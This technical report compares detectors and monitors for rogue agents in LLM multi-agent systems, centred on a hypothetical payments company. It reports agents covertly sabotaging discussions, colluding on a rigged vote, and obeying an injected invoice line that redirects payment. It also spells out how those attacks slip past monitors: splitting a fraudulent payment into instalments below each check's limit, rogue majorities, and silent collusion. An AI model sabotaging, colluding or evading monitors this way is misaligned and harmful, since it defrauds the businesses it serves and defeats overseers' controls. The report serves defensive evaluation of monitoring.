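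The researchers tested LumiMAS on seven applications with three to five agents each, including two travel planners, a story writer and a system that analyses home inspection reports. They simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each. Five applications contained attacks, while the other two provoked hallucinations (invented facts) and social bias. The table compares the combined detector with a judge using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the five CrewAI applications.

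| Failure | LumiMAS: detection rate | LumiMAS: false positives | LLM judge: detection rate | LLM judge: false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Social bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Injection by the user (three attacks) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Injection through a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned document database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

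LumiMAS had an average detection rate of 77% and an average false positive rate of 27% across the seven failure scenarios used for this table. It took 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest approach based on a language model averaged 8.4 seconds. The language-model judge used about 2,200 to 6,600 tokens per decision.

The good result for web pages depends on the kind of attack. The malicious page lured agents into following one deceptive link after another, which made their runs unusual in length and structure. LogBERT, an older detector that uses only the order of log events, did equally well, with a detection rate of 97% and 5% false positives. A hidden line that changes one account number would not make a run's length or structure unusual in this way.

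The poisoned database is closer to invoice fraud, because the agents do their usual work with false information. The combined detector was 48% accurate on this attack, slightly worse than a coin toss. The embeddings alone caught 71% of the poisoned runs, with 28% false positives. The performance indicators were almost useless here, and adding them made the result worse.

In LumiMAS's second stage, a language model classifies the runs that the detector has flagged. It can dismiss an alarm by labelling the run benign, and Solomon and colleagues report that this cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. But the classifier often labelled attacks as hallucinations, so a hallucination label does not rule out an attacker.

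Changes to the application can also sharply raise the detector's false positive rate. Giving the agents of one travel planner a new weather tool raised it from 25% to 89%, while rewording an agent's description raised it only to 27%. Retraining takes just over an hour on an ordinary processor, but the company first has to collect normal runs of the new version.

LumiMAS is fast enough to run during a payment, but many of its indicators are available only once an agent has finished. The payments company would have to run it on the incomplete log, after the approver finishes and before the payer starts, because waiting for the full log would delay the alarm until after the transfer.

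### TraceAegis

An alarm from LumiMAS consists of a number, whereas *TraceAegis* learns rules that people can read. It uses only tool calls, and it learns from normal traces in four steps:

1. It assigns each tool a level according to the tool's earliest position in any trace, and adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. Tools on the same level may run in any order.
2. It splits each trace into short units that follow the levels. In a clinic, a visit that leads from symptoms to both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
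3. A language model turns each unit into a rule with conditions and an action, such as "knee pain → orthopaedics".
4. The language model merges rules of the same type, for example into "knee pain or arm pain → orthopaedics".

TraceAegis checks a new trace by splitting it in the same way and testing whether each unit has occurred before. If any unit is new, TraceAegis flags the trace as a structural anomaly. Otherwise, a language model compares the conditions with the learned rules and looks for semantic anomalies, such as the agent sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

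The researchers built two test systems, the clinic and a procurement agent that routes purchase requests by item, budget and purchasing method. For each they collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unfamiliar, malicious sequence of calls. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as when the agent sent the equipment division a request for a service.

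The procurement agent resembles the payments system more closely. With GPT-OSS-120B as its language model, TraceAegis detected 93% of the abnormal procurement traces, while the same model on its own detected 49%. TraceAegis caught all 150 structural anomalies. It also caught 130 of the 150 semantic anomalies, compared with 13 for the model alone. In the clinic, TraceAegis's highest detection rate was 97%, also with GPT-OSS-120B.

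The paper does not report false positive rates, but one can calculate them from its other figures, which are consistent with a test on 300 normal traces. On that basis, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 18 normal traces (6%) in procurement, compared with about 7 for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Most of the gain in detection is real, but false alarms more than doubled. The experiments do not measure time or cost. The structural check needs only ordinary software, while each semantic check requires a language model.

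Without splitting the traces, F1 in the clinic test fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B, because the learned rules mixed up several departments. In a separate test at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 anomalies that testers had inserted into a working agent's sequence of calls. One of these attacks moved a verification step to after the final report, a change that checking messages one at a time would probably miss.

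TraceAegis has two weaknesses that matter for payments. Its semantic check treats two sets of conditions as matching if at least one pair of items is similar, so a transfer with a familiar supplier's name and an unfamiliar account number could pass. The method also never discards a relationship it has learned, so a rogue trace in the training data distorts the rules until someone removes the trace and rebuilds the rules.

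### Apollo Research's Watcher

Watcher combines fixed rules with two language models. Apollo Research announced it in *Apollo x Tailscale* (February 2026) as a tool that analyses coding agents and flags failures, with blocking still planned. Its *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a later version that can stop a tool call before it runs. It works with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and developers can connect other agents.

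Watcher checks each proposed action in up to three stages. Rules approve or refuse 55% of actions immediately. A cheap, fast model then approves the actions that seem clearly safe, about 39% of the total, and passes the remaining 6% or so to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. In Apollo's everyday use, Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions, either automatically or by asking the user.

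Both models score severity from 1 to 10, and the default threshold is 6. The score covers the damage an action would do and what the action reveals about the agent. An agent that gives itself administrator rights for no reason may have done no harm yet, but it is probably no longer following its task. Sending money without clear authorisation scores 9.

Apollo reports that the default version caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. A cheaper version caught 88.4% and added 1–3% to the cost.

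These figures come from the vendor, Apollo, and several choices make them look better than a buyer should expect. The failures are synthetic, and the severity scores come largely from language models, which Apollo checked against more than 100 hand-labelled steps. Apollo also tuned its instructions, models and thresholds for these evaluations, so performance on new data may be worse. The two headline rates leave out severities 4 to 7, where the right decision is least clear.

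Detection also depends on what the models can read. According to an earlier version of Apollo Research's *Watcher*, the cheap model saw only the user's last message as context. Apollo now recommends giving a monitor the whole conversation except the results of tool calls, which use most of the tokens and improve detection only slightly. Leaving out those results may be sensible for coding, but it would be a bad choice for the payments company, because an invoice's text arrives as the result of a tool call and the judge would never see the hidden line.

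Watcher also has "trailing" monitors, which periodically read a longer part of the session in the background. They look for problems that no single action reveals, such as an agent that was told to fix a login bug but gradually rewrites the whole test suite.

### One fraudulent invoice

Suppose the payments company receives an €8,000 invoice in the name of a known supplier, with the hidden line about a change of bank. The invoice reader passes on the new account number and the claim that nobody needs to check it. The approver skips the vendor checker and tells the payer to send the money. Nobody has tested these checks on the invented company, so the results below are predictions based on how the checks are designed.

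| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Form of the transfer call | Passes, since every field is well formed |
| Limit rule | €8,000 against the €10,000 limit | Passes |
| Account rule | Account number against the supplier file | Fires |
| Injection classifier | Text of the invoice | May fire, but the line resembles an ordinary business notice |
| Embedding distance | Invoice reader's message | Probably passes, since changes of bank are a normal topic |
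| LumiMAS | Indicators and embeddings for the whole run | May fire, because the vendor checker never ran |
| TraceAegis | Order and content of tool calls | Fires, because no database lookup came before the transfer |
| LLM judge | Whole trace with the invoice text | Probably fires |

The account rule uses the fewest resources of the checks that fire, and it can fire before the transfer. It would still fire if the approver had called the vendor checker and ignored its answer, whereas TraceAegis would then classify the order of tool calls as normal. The rule would also fire whenever a supplier really changes banks, until an employee confirms the change and updates the file.

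A judge could help that employee by pointing out the hidden line, but it should not be able to overrule the account rule. Otherwise, an attacker could get the payment through by writing text that leads the judge to approve it.

### Five payments of €8,000

Now suppose that an accomplice, already a supplier with an account on file, sends a false invoice for €40,000. The company allows payment in instalments. A compromised approver splits the amount into five instructions of €8,000 and issues one each day, so that the human reviewer never sees the invoice. Each time, it calls the vendor checker, gets a match and attaches a new approval number.

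All five payments pass every check in the table. The calls are well formed, the account is on file and each amount is below the limit. The messages use the same words as other payment instructions, so neither a classifier nor an embedding detector flags them. Each run has the usual length and order of tool calls, so LumiMAS and TraceAegis detect no anomaly. To a judge that reads one day's trace, the payment looks like an authorised instalment to a known supplier.

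A better model would not solve this problem. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of payment *i*, the limit rule tests each payment separately:

a<sub>i</sub> ≤ €10,000 for every i

The company actually wants to limit the sum:

a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> + a<sub>4</sub> + a<sub>5</sub> ≤ €10,000

Each of the five payments meets the first condition, but the sum in the second condition is €40,000. A check that covers only one payment must treat the third fraudulent instalment exactly like a genuine €8,000 instalment with the same details, so it can stop the fraud only by also stopping the genuine payment. Lowering the limit to €2,000 would not help much, because the approver could make 20 payments instead, and the human reviewer would have to review many more ordinary invoices.

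To enforce the seven-day limit in the payer's statement of authority, the software has to keep a running total for each supplier, outside the agents and across sessions. The limit would then stop the second instalment, which brings the week's total to €16,000. One of Watcher's trailing monitors might notice the pattern if all five payments belonged to one session, but a monitor that starts afresh with each invoice would not.

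Even then, the approver could pay one instalment every eight days and finish in just over a month. It could also divide the money among several accomplices, keeping each below the limit. A longer period and a limit on total spending would make this harder, but would also send more legitimate payments to the human reviewer.

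## Comparing agents by their messages, their past and their internal activations

A running total stops the five instalments only because someone knew in advance which sum to limit. To judge behaviour that no rule covers, a detector can compare an agent with its own past, with the other agents in the same conversation, or with the internal state of its model during normal work. The research detectors AgentXposed, XG-Guard and AcMAS each rely mainly on one of these comparisons.

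### AgentXposed and an agent's own past

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies rogue agents that stay fluent, polite and in role while they spoil a team's work. Such an agent may argue for a defensible but worse answer, shift the group towards a different question, present an invented fact as common knowledge, or drag out the discussion to use up tokens. In one test on programming tasks, shifting the question cut a team's accuracy from 84% to 51%.

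AgentXposed reads only the task, the agents' openly stated roles and their messages, so it works with models behind a provider's API. It has three steps:

1. **Profile.** A language model reads an agent's role and early messages and scores it from 1 to 10 on six traits. The traits come from HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty-humility, a trait that psychologists have linked to deceptive behaviour.
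2. **Watch.** The language model scores the agent again as the conversation continues. AgentXposed averages the changes since the first profile and starts questioning if the average exceeds 1.
3. **Question.** AgentXposed asks the agent a series of indirect questions, each based on its earlier answers, and updates the scores after every reply. The method borrows from the Reid technique, which police use in interrogations. The size of the final change decides whether AgentXposed identifies the agent as rogue.

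If *s<sub>k,0</sub>* is the first score on trait *k* and *s<sub>k,t</sub>* the score after turn *t*, the average change is:

Δ<sub>t</sub> = (|s<sub>1,t</sub> − s<sub>1,0</sub>| + … + |s<sub>6,t</sub> − s<sub>6,0</sub>|) / 6

Suppose the approver in the payments system starts with scores of 8, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 6, and later scores 5, 4, 6, 5, 8 and 6. The changes total 7, an average of about 1.17, which is enough to start the questioning. The scores summarise how the agent writes and argues, whether or not the model has a personality.

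Xie and colleagues tested detection on conversations about MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with one rogue agent per team. F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the four covert attacks and three ways of organising the team. AgentXposed was best at detecting agents that argued for a worse answer and worst at detecting agents that caused delays, because a stalling agent's messages look much like a careful agent's. Two undisguised attacks were easier to detect, with F1 above 0.89 when a coordinator led the team.

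Xie and colleagues give no false positive rate, but their precision and recall figures are consistent with a test of 80 rogue cases per attack. If so, AgentXposed caught 45 to 62 of them and wrongly flagged 12 to 16 honest agents. If each team had two honest members, the false positive rate would be 7.5–10%.

Two other personality models, tried in place of HEXACO, both did worse. This comparison does not show whether personality scores help at all, because it does not include an ordinary LLM judge that reads the conversation and looks for sabotage.

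An agent that is rogue from its first message may show little change afterwards, because its first profile already reflects rogue behaviour. The attackers in these tests had covert instructions from the start, so the questioning may account for much of the detection. The first profile should be a better guide when an attacker takes over an agent halfway through a conversation.

### XG-Guard and the theme of a conversation

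XG-Guard, described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compares an agent's messages with those of the other agents at the same moment. The method relies on the assumption that most agents in a conversation are honest and write about the same topic. The average of their messages then represents the conversation's theme, and a rogue agent's messages should be far from that average.

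The detector needs the text of every agent's message and a map of who sends messages to whom. It does not need the weights of the agents' models. Its calculation runs as follows:

1. A small language model computes one embedding for each agent's whole message and one for each token in it. The token embeddings are there to catch a few harmful words inside a long, ordinary answer.
2. A graph neural network, which is a model that works on nodes and their connections, mixes each agent's embedding with those of the agents that write to it. XG-Guard then adds the agent's original embedding back, so that a rogue agent does not blend into its neighbours.
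3. XG-Guard averages the results over all agents. This gives two prototypes of the theme, one for whole messages and one for tokens.
4. It measures each agent's distance from both prototypes.
5. It rescales the two sets of distances to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and combines them.

With *S<sub>i</sub>* as agent *i*'s rescaled message distance and *T<sub>i</sub>* as its rescaled token distance, the anomaly score is:

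score<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>i</sub> + Cov(S, T) × T<sub>i</sub>

The covariance, Cov(*S*, *T*), is positive if agents with high message distances also tend to have high token distances. If different agents stand out on the two measures, the covariance is small or negative. The token distances then have little weight or, if it is negative, a high token distance makes an agent count as less unusual.

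Suppose five agents discuss whether an invoice is genuine. To keep the arithmetic short, each message's position is a single number instead of a full embedding. The five positions average 3, so the prototype is 3. The token distances are invented.

| Agent | Position | Message distance | Token distance | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.30 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.44 |
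| D | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2.04 |
| E | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.49 |

The covariance is 0.94, and agent E's rescaled distances are 1.77 and 1.83. Its score is therefore 1.77 + 0.94 × 1.83 = 3.49, which clearly stands out from the other agents' scores.

XG-Guard is trained only on normal conversations, so it needs no examples of attacks. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than that of another.

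Pan and colleagues tested it on six combinations of task and attack, including false instructions, misused tools and false memories. The agents communicated in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen rogue agent a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one (50% for random guessing).

XG-Guard's AUROC ranged from 87% to 99.6%. Two of the 24 results were below 90%, although the paper claims more than 90% in every setting. BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also learns without labelled attacks, got 56–94%. G-Safeguard, which trains on labelled attacks, got 95–100%.

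When Pan and colleagues replaced the rule for combining the two distances with a plain average, AUROC on the tool attacks fell from over 98% to about 48%, lower than when they left out the tokens.

The token distances also help explain an alarm. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted the words "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation marks too, because their embeddings include information from the surrounding words.

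AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it involves no alarm threshold. In the experiments, XG-Guard flagged the three agents with the highest scores in every conversation. In the example above, it would flag E along with A and C, which did nothing wrong. It would also flag three agents in a conversation with no rogue agent. In the four-agent payments system, this rule would cut off three agents on every invoice, so the company would need to set its own threshold.

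The payments system is also a poor fit because its invoice reader and payer have different jobs, whereas agents that debate the same question should write similar things. The company would do better to compare several copies of the invoice reader with one another, or the payer with earlier payers.

### AcMAS and the model's internal activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine which token the model writes next. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Go Rogue* that an attack can disturb a model's activations even when the resulting message looks harmless.

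Their detector, AcMAS, reads the last layer's activations at the last token an agent writes. It first takes the activations from about 100 responses written during normal work, scales each set to length 1 and averages them into a prototype, μ. For a new response with activations *h*, it calculates δ, the cosine distance between *h* and μ, and flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, 0.12 by default. As with LumiMAS, the researchers needed some examples of attacks to choose the threshold. Reading the activations and calculating the distance took about 3 milliseconds per response, roughly 0.2% of the time the model took to write it.

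An operator can read a model's activations only by running the model itself, which requires the weights. A provider's API returns text and perhaps token probabilities, but not these activations. A company that rents a closed model therefore cannot use AcMAS, though the provider could run something similar. Xu and colleagues point out that many companies keep sensitive tasks on local open-weight models. If the vendor checker in the payments system ran locally because it handles supplier data, while the other three agents used a provider's model, AcMAS could monitor only the vendor checker.

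Each model also needs its own prototype, because the activations of two different models are not comparable. The researchers tested four models but never mixed them in one system.

#### Agents that do not act in step

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard assume a synchronous system, in which all agents write once per round and then read one another's messages. They build a graph of each round and search it for anomalous agents.

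In an asynchronous system, an agent runs whenever its task is ready. In the payments system, for example, the payer does nothing until the approver writes to it, while the invoice reader may already be on its fourth invoice. A graph of the system at any moment would mix new messages with old ones and include agents that are waiting. Such graphs differ from those the detector was trained on, so it can flag a delay as an anomaly or compare messages about different invoices. AcMAS avoids this problem by judging each response separately.

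Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of system with five combinations of task and attack. The table shows averages over the five, calculated from their detailed results.

| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False positives, synchronous | False positives, asynchronous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% |

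The paper's summary gives AcMAS an F1 advantage of 0.22 in synchronous systems (0.94 against 0.72) and 0.55 in asynchronous ones (0.93 against 0.38). The two gaps use different baselines, since 0.72 is roughly the result for G-Safeguard alone, while 0.38 is the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Against G-Safeguard alone, the asynchronous gap is about 0.50. This is still large, but G-Safeguard's F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 for AcMAS.

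A 5% false positive rate is too high for an automatic response in daily use. If rogue cases were as rare as in the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, AcMAS would raise more than ten false alarms for every correct one.

The rate also holds only for the kind of work used to build the prototype. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from common-sense questions and then used AcMAS on tasks with tools, it flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 normal examples of the new work to the old prototype made no difference, but adding 300 cut the false positive rate to 7%. The researchers say that building a new prototype from scratch takes only 50 to 100 examples, so a company that changes an agent's task should do that instead of adding to the old one.

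#### Restoring an agent

Most detectors of this kind cut off a flagged agent, which can leave the others without information they need. AcMAS instead changes the agent's activations and has it write the response again:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h),  λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), limited to between 0 and 1

If δ is 0.20, λ is about 0.35, so the activations move about 35% of the way towards the prototype. If δ is 0.35 or more, the prototype replaces them completely. Writing the new response added 185 milliseconds.

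In the reported results on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, five specialised agents found the exact answer 62.1% of the time without an attack and 4.4% under attack. Under attack, accuracy rose to 35.5% when G-Safeguard cut off suspected agents, and to 61.9% when AcMAS restored them instead.

However, an average of activations from other tasks probably cannot supply a missing fact. In the paper's example, the agent's memory falsely records that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and the restored agent correctly answers that he was born in what is now South Africa. The model may have learned this in training, but it will not have learned a supplier's bank account number. If an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice reader's memory, moving the agent's activations will not produce the right one, and the false number stays in memory until someone deletes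 it.

### Receiving an instruction and following it

A useful detector should distinguish an agent that obeys a malicious instruction from one that reads it and refuses, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether AcMAS can do this. In the prompts they print for their memory attacks, the attacking agent also has different standing instructions from the honest agents, including an order to convince the others of its answer, so the detector could have learned to recognise that difference.

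In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this directly. They rebuilt the detection step of AcMAS from its paper because the code was not public. Committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a secret instruction to push the option that the evidence did not support. Others received the same instruction and a note saying that they had decided to refuse.

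| Agents | What they received | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| Colluders | The secret instruction | 88% |
| Refusers | The secret instruction and a note that they refuse it | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | An honest extra instruction and a private channel | 76% |
| Ordinary members | Nothing extra | 19% |

The rebuilt detector mostly responded to the presence of an extra instruction. It separated colluders from ordinary members well (AUROC 0.93) but was close to guessing between colluders and refusers (0.57). Separating colluders from ordinary members also needs little access to the model, since a simple classifier reached 0.88 without activations, using only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size.

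Mohsin and Rahman's test differs from the original experiments in its task, its model (Qwen3-14B) and its use of agents that worked together in secret. They also did not test restoration. The original implementation might do better, but their test includes the case that matters most for judging the method, and the AcMAS paper reports no competing result for that case.

An alarm of this kind would still be useful to the payments company because it would suggest that something unusual had reached the invoice reader, even if the agent ignored it. But it would not prove that the agent is rogue. Automatic restoration could do harm here, because if the invoice reader reported a hidden instruction, the restoration might remove that warning.

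Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether activations reveal the decision itself. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join the scheme, and trained a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) to separate those who joined from those who refused. On new cases, the probe ranked a joiner above a refuser 98% of the time, so the activations contain information about the choice. But with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, and more training examples did not help.

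A different probe ranked agents with a rogue goal in their model's weights, and no instruction mentioning it, above normal agents more than 99% of the time. This case resembles a planted agent with a tampered model. At the threshold used in earlier tests, the probe flagged every conversation with a tampered agent, but also 21–28% of those without one. The company would have to reset the threshold using its own traffic.

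These results also show a limit of detectors that read only messages, such as XG-Guard and AgentXposed. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the rigged option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option each member had publicly supported in each round. It caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Most of the silent attempts failed, but a company would still want to know that its agents had tried to collude.

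### Why the reported scores cannot be ranked

An F1 of 0.94 for AcMAS looks better than 0.81 for AgentXposed, but the two numbers come from different tests.

| | AgentXposed | XG-Guard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Exam questions | Common-sense, exam and maths questions; tool use; document retrieval | Common-sense and maths questions; tool use; document retrieval; questions requiring several facts |
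| Number of agents | Small teams, one rogue agent each | Not stated | 8 to 80 in tests of scale; up to 40% rogue in the main tests |
| Communication | Coordinator, layers or equal peers | Chain, tree, star or random network | Synchronous and asynchronous |
| Agents' models | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini; also DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b; also DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B |
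| Attacks | Covert sabotage of a discussion | False instructions, misused tools, false memories | Disguised false instructions, manipulated tool results, false memories |
| Main result | F1 0.65–0.81 | AUROC 0.87–0.996 | F1 0.92–0.95 |
| False positives | About 12–16 honest agents per test (calculated) | Not stated; always flags three agents | 4–7% |

A detector can have a near-perfect AUROC, because it ranks rogue agents above normal ones almost every time, and still have a low F1 because its threshold is in the wrong place. F1 also depends on the share of rogue cases in the test. After the change of task, AcMAS flagged everything and still had an F1 of 0.49, which is about what a detector that flags everything would get if a third of the cases were rogue.

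G-Safeguard's results in two of these papers show how much the test matters. Pan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 98–100% on attacks that plant false instructions among common-sense questions. Xu and colleagues disguised the attacks to read like ordinary text and measured 94% in synchronous systems and 71% in asynchronous ones. The spread in these results is larger than many of the gaps between rival detectors.

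A fair ranking would require running every detector on the same recorded conversations, with the same attacks and false positive rate. Newer work only partly meets this standard. *SAIGuard* (2026), for example, compares its own detector with XG-Guard, G-Safeguard and four others, so the test is not independent. To choose a detector, the payments company could replay a few thousand normal invoices and some staged frauds through each candidate.

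### The honest dissenter

In the example of five agents discussing an invoice, E could instead be honest and the only one to notice the hidden line about a change of bank. It writes that the invoice is probably fraudulent, while the others write that everything is in order. E's message is still far from the average, so its score is still 3.49. The formula cannot distinguish a saboteur from a whistleblower, so a system that automatically cuts off the agent with the highest score would remove the only agent that was right.

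This problem affects any detector that treats agreement as normal. It also helps attackers avoid detection. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) showed that detectors based on text embeddings work less well when rogue messages read like honest ones or when honest agents disagree among themselves.

Comparing E with its own past solves only part of the problem. AgentXposed might detect that a normally agreeable agent has become insistent and question it. Questioning E does less harm than removing it, and E's answers could lead someone to notice the hidden line, but the final decision still depends on how far E's trait scores have moved. AcMAS does not measure agreement, so E's dissent alone should not trigger it, but the text E read might, as it did for the refusers in Mohsin and Rahman's committees.

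A better way to settle the disagreement is to check E's claim that the account number has changed. The company can compare the number with the one on file, and the words XG-Guard highlights could help a reviewer find the right sentence. The company then treats the alarm as a sign that the agents disagree about something important, and holds the payment until someone has found out who is right.

When agents disagree about a question that no record can settle, such as whether a supplier's price is reasonable, a human has to read their arguments. The number of agents on each side is weak evidence, particularly if they all run on the same model.

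### When most agents are compromised

XG-Guard's prototype is an average, so a rogue majority can pull it towards themselves. Suppose A and B are honest, with positions 1 and 2, while C, D and E are rogue and all have position 7. The average is 4.8, which is 3.8 from A, 2.8 from B and only 2.2 from the rogue agents. If the detector ranked agents by message distance, it would flag A first and B second. With two rogue agents out of five (positions 1, 2, 2, 7 and 7), it would still rank the rogue agents first, but by a small margin, since they are 3.2 from the average and the furthest honest agent is 2.8 from it.

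An attacker can control a majority without breaking into three agents separately. One compromised agent can persuade the others, or a bad update to a shared component can change all of them at once, as the compromised version of LiteLLM could have done. Comparing the agents with one another would not reveal a bad update that changed them all in the same way, but comparing them with last week's traces might.

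Some newer detectors try to deal with agents that have been persuaded by other agents. *INFA-Guard* (2026) sorts agents into attacking, infected and benign ones. It stops the attacking agents from spreading false information and tries to return the infected ones to normal. *PropGuard* (2026) aims to trace how a harmful message travelled between agents and over time, and to repair the damage along the way. Unlike a majority vote, tracing can identify the agent that first introduced a false account number, however many others repeat it. Tracing requires a log of where each piece of text came from.

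AcMAS is less vulnerable to a rogue majority because its prototype comes from earlier, normal work. Xu and colleagues report that its F1 stays above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised and declines beyond that. With 75% compromised, the system still produced a final answer for 82% of its tasks, compared with 52% for the methods that cut agents off, though these answers may have been wrong.

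A design choice explains why AcMAS declines at all. In synchronous systems, it updates the prototype after every round:

new μ = 0.7 × old μ + 0.3 × average of the agents it judged normal

This lets the prototype follow legitimate changes in the conversation. Without it, F1 on one task fell from 0.95 to 0.87. But every rogue agent that AcMAS misses helps define what counts as normal in the next round. If AcMAS missed every rogue agent and wrongly excluded every honest one, about two-thirds of the prototype would come from rogue agents after three rounds (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66).

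In asynchronous systems, AcMAS keeps the prototype fixed. Rogue behaviour cannot change a fixed prototype in this way, so the share of compromised agents should matter much less, provided that the original examples contained no rogue behaviour. However, a fixed prototype causes more false alarms as the agents' legitimate work changes. The payments company could use one fixed prototype for detection and, as with any other baseline, have a person review the new examples before replacing the prototype.

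## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to an alarm

AcMAS flags an agent when its distance from normal exceeds 0.12, and Watcher by default acts on a severity of 6. Lowering such a threshold misses fewer rogue agents but raises more false alarms. Rogue agents are rare in daily use, so false alarms usually outnumber real ones by far more than published tests would suggest.

### How many alarms are real

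Suppose a payment provider runs the four agents for many companies and handles 100,000 invoices a day, each in its own session. Ten of the sessions are rogue. The provider's detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which gives these results each day:

- **True alarms:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- **False alarms:** 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- **Precision:** 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

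A reviewer would have to open about 106 alarms to find one rogue session. If π is the share of sessions that are rogue, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For half of the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal:

F = πD / (1 − π) = 0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.000095

The detector could then flag only about one normal session in 10,500. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, because it would add half a true alarm a day and leave the 1,000 false ones. The provider would also have to test the detector on at least about 32,000 normal sessions, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 10,500.

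Published tests rarely come close to these conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and TrajAD. In the tests that mixed normal and rogue cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then trained several detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. At the provider's rate of one rogue session in 10,000, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every true one.

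At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the normal sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

### Starting from the reviewers' time

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, the provider's 1,009 daily alarms would take 168 hours, a day's work for 21 people. This detector alone could double the load of a very large security team. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organisation already receives roughly 100 security alerts a day and the largest approach 1,000, although some reports give more than ten thousand.

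*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alarms a team can handle. Two full-time reviewers could open about 100 alarms a day, so the provider can flag about 0.1% of its normal sessions. It would run the detector on recorded normal sessions and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. If this lowered the detection rate from 95% to 70%, the provider would miss 2.5 more rogue sessions a day but have 900 fewer alarms to review, and precision would rise to about 6.5%.

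This method needs no examples of attacks, but it needs many normal sessions. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, only ten lie above the threshold, so a few unusual invoices could shift the threshold noticeably.

Judges that give whole-number scores also limit how finely a threshold can be set, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out. If a judge gives the maximum score to 0.5% of normal sessions, or 500 a day, any threshold that flags anything will flag all of them. Averaging the scores of several judges would produce finer steps.

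OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows that large-scale monitoring can produce few alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the system monitored tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. Many came from OpenAI staff testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but the detection rate is harder to judge because employees can report only what they notice.

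### False alarms in long sessions

The 1% in the provider's example applies to whole sessions, whereas many checks run on every tool call. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of normal calls and a session contains 200 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal session is:

1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 18%

At this rate, about 18,000 normal sessions a day would contain a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of normal sessions, the check could flag only about one normal call in 20,000.

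False alarms in the same session are correlated, because the calls share the same instructions, documents and model. An invoice with an unusual layout may trigger the same check at every step. The rate per call is therefore a poor guide to the share of sessions with a false alarm. That share would be only 0.1% if each affected session had 200 false alarms, and 20% if no session had more than one.

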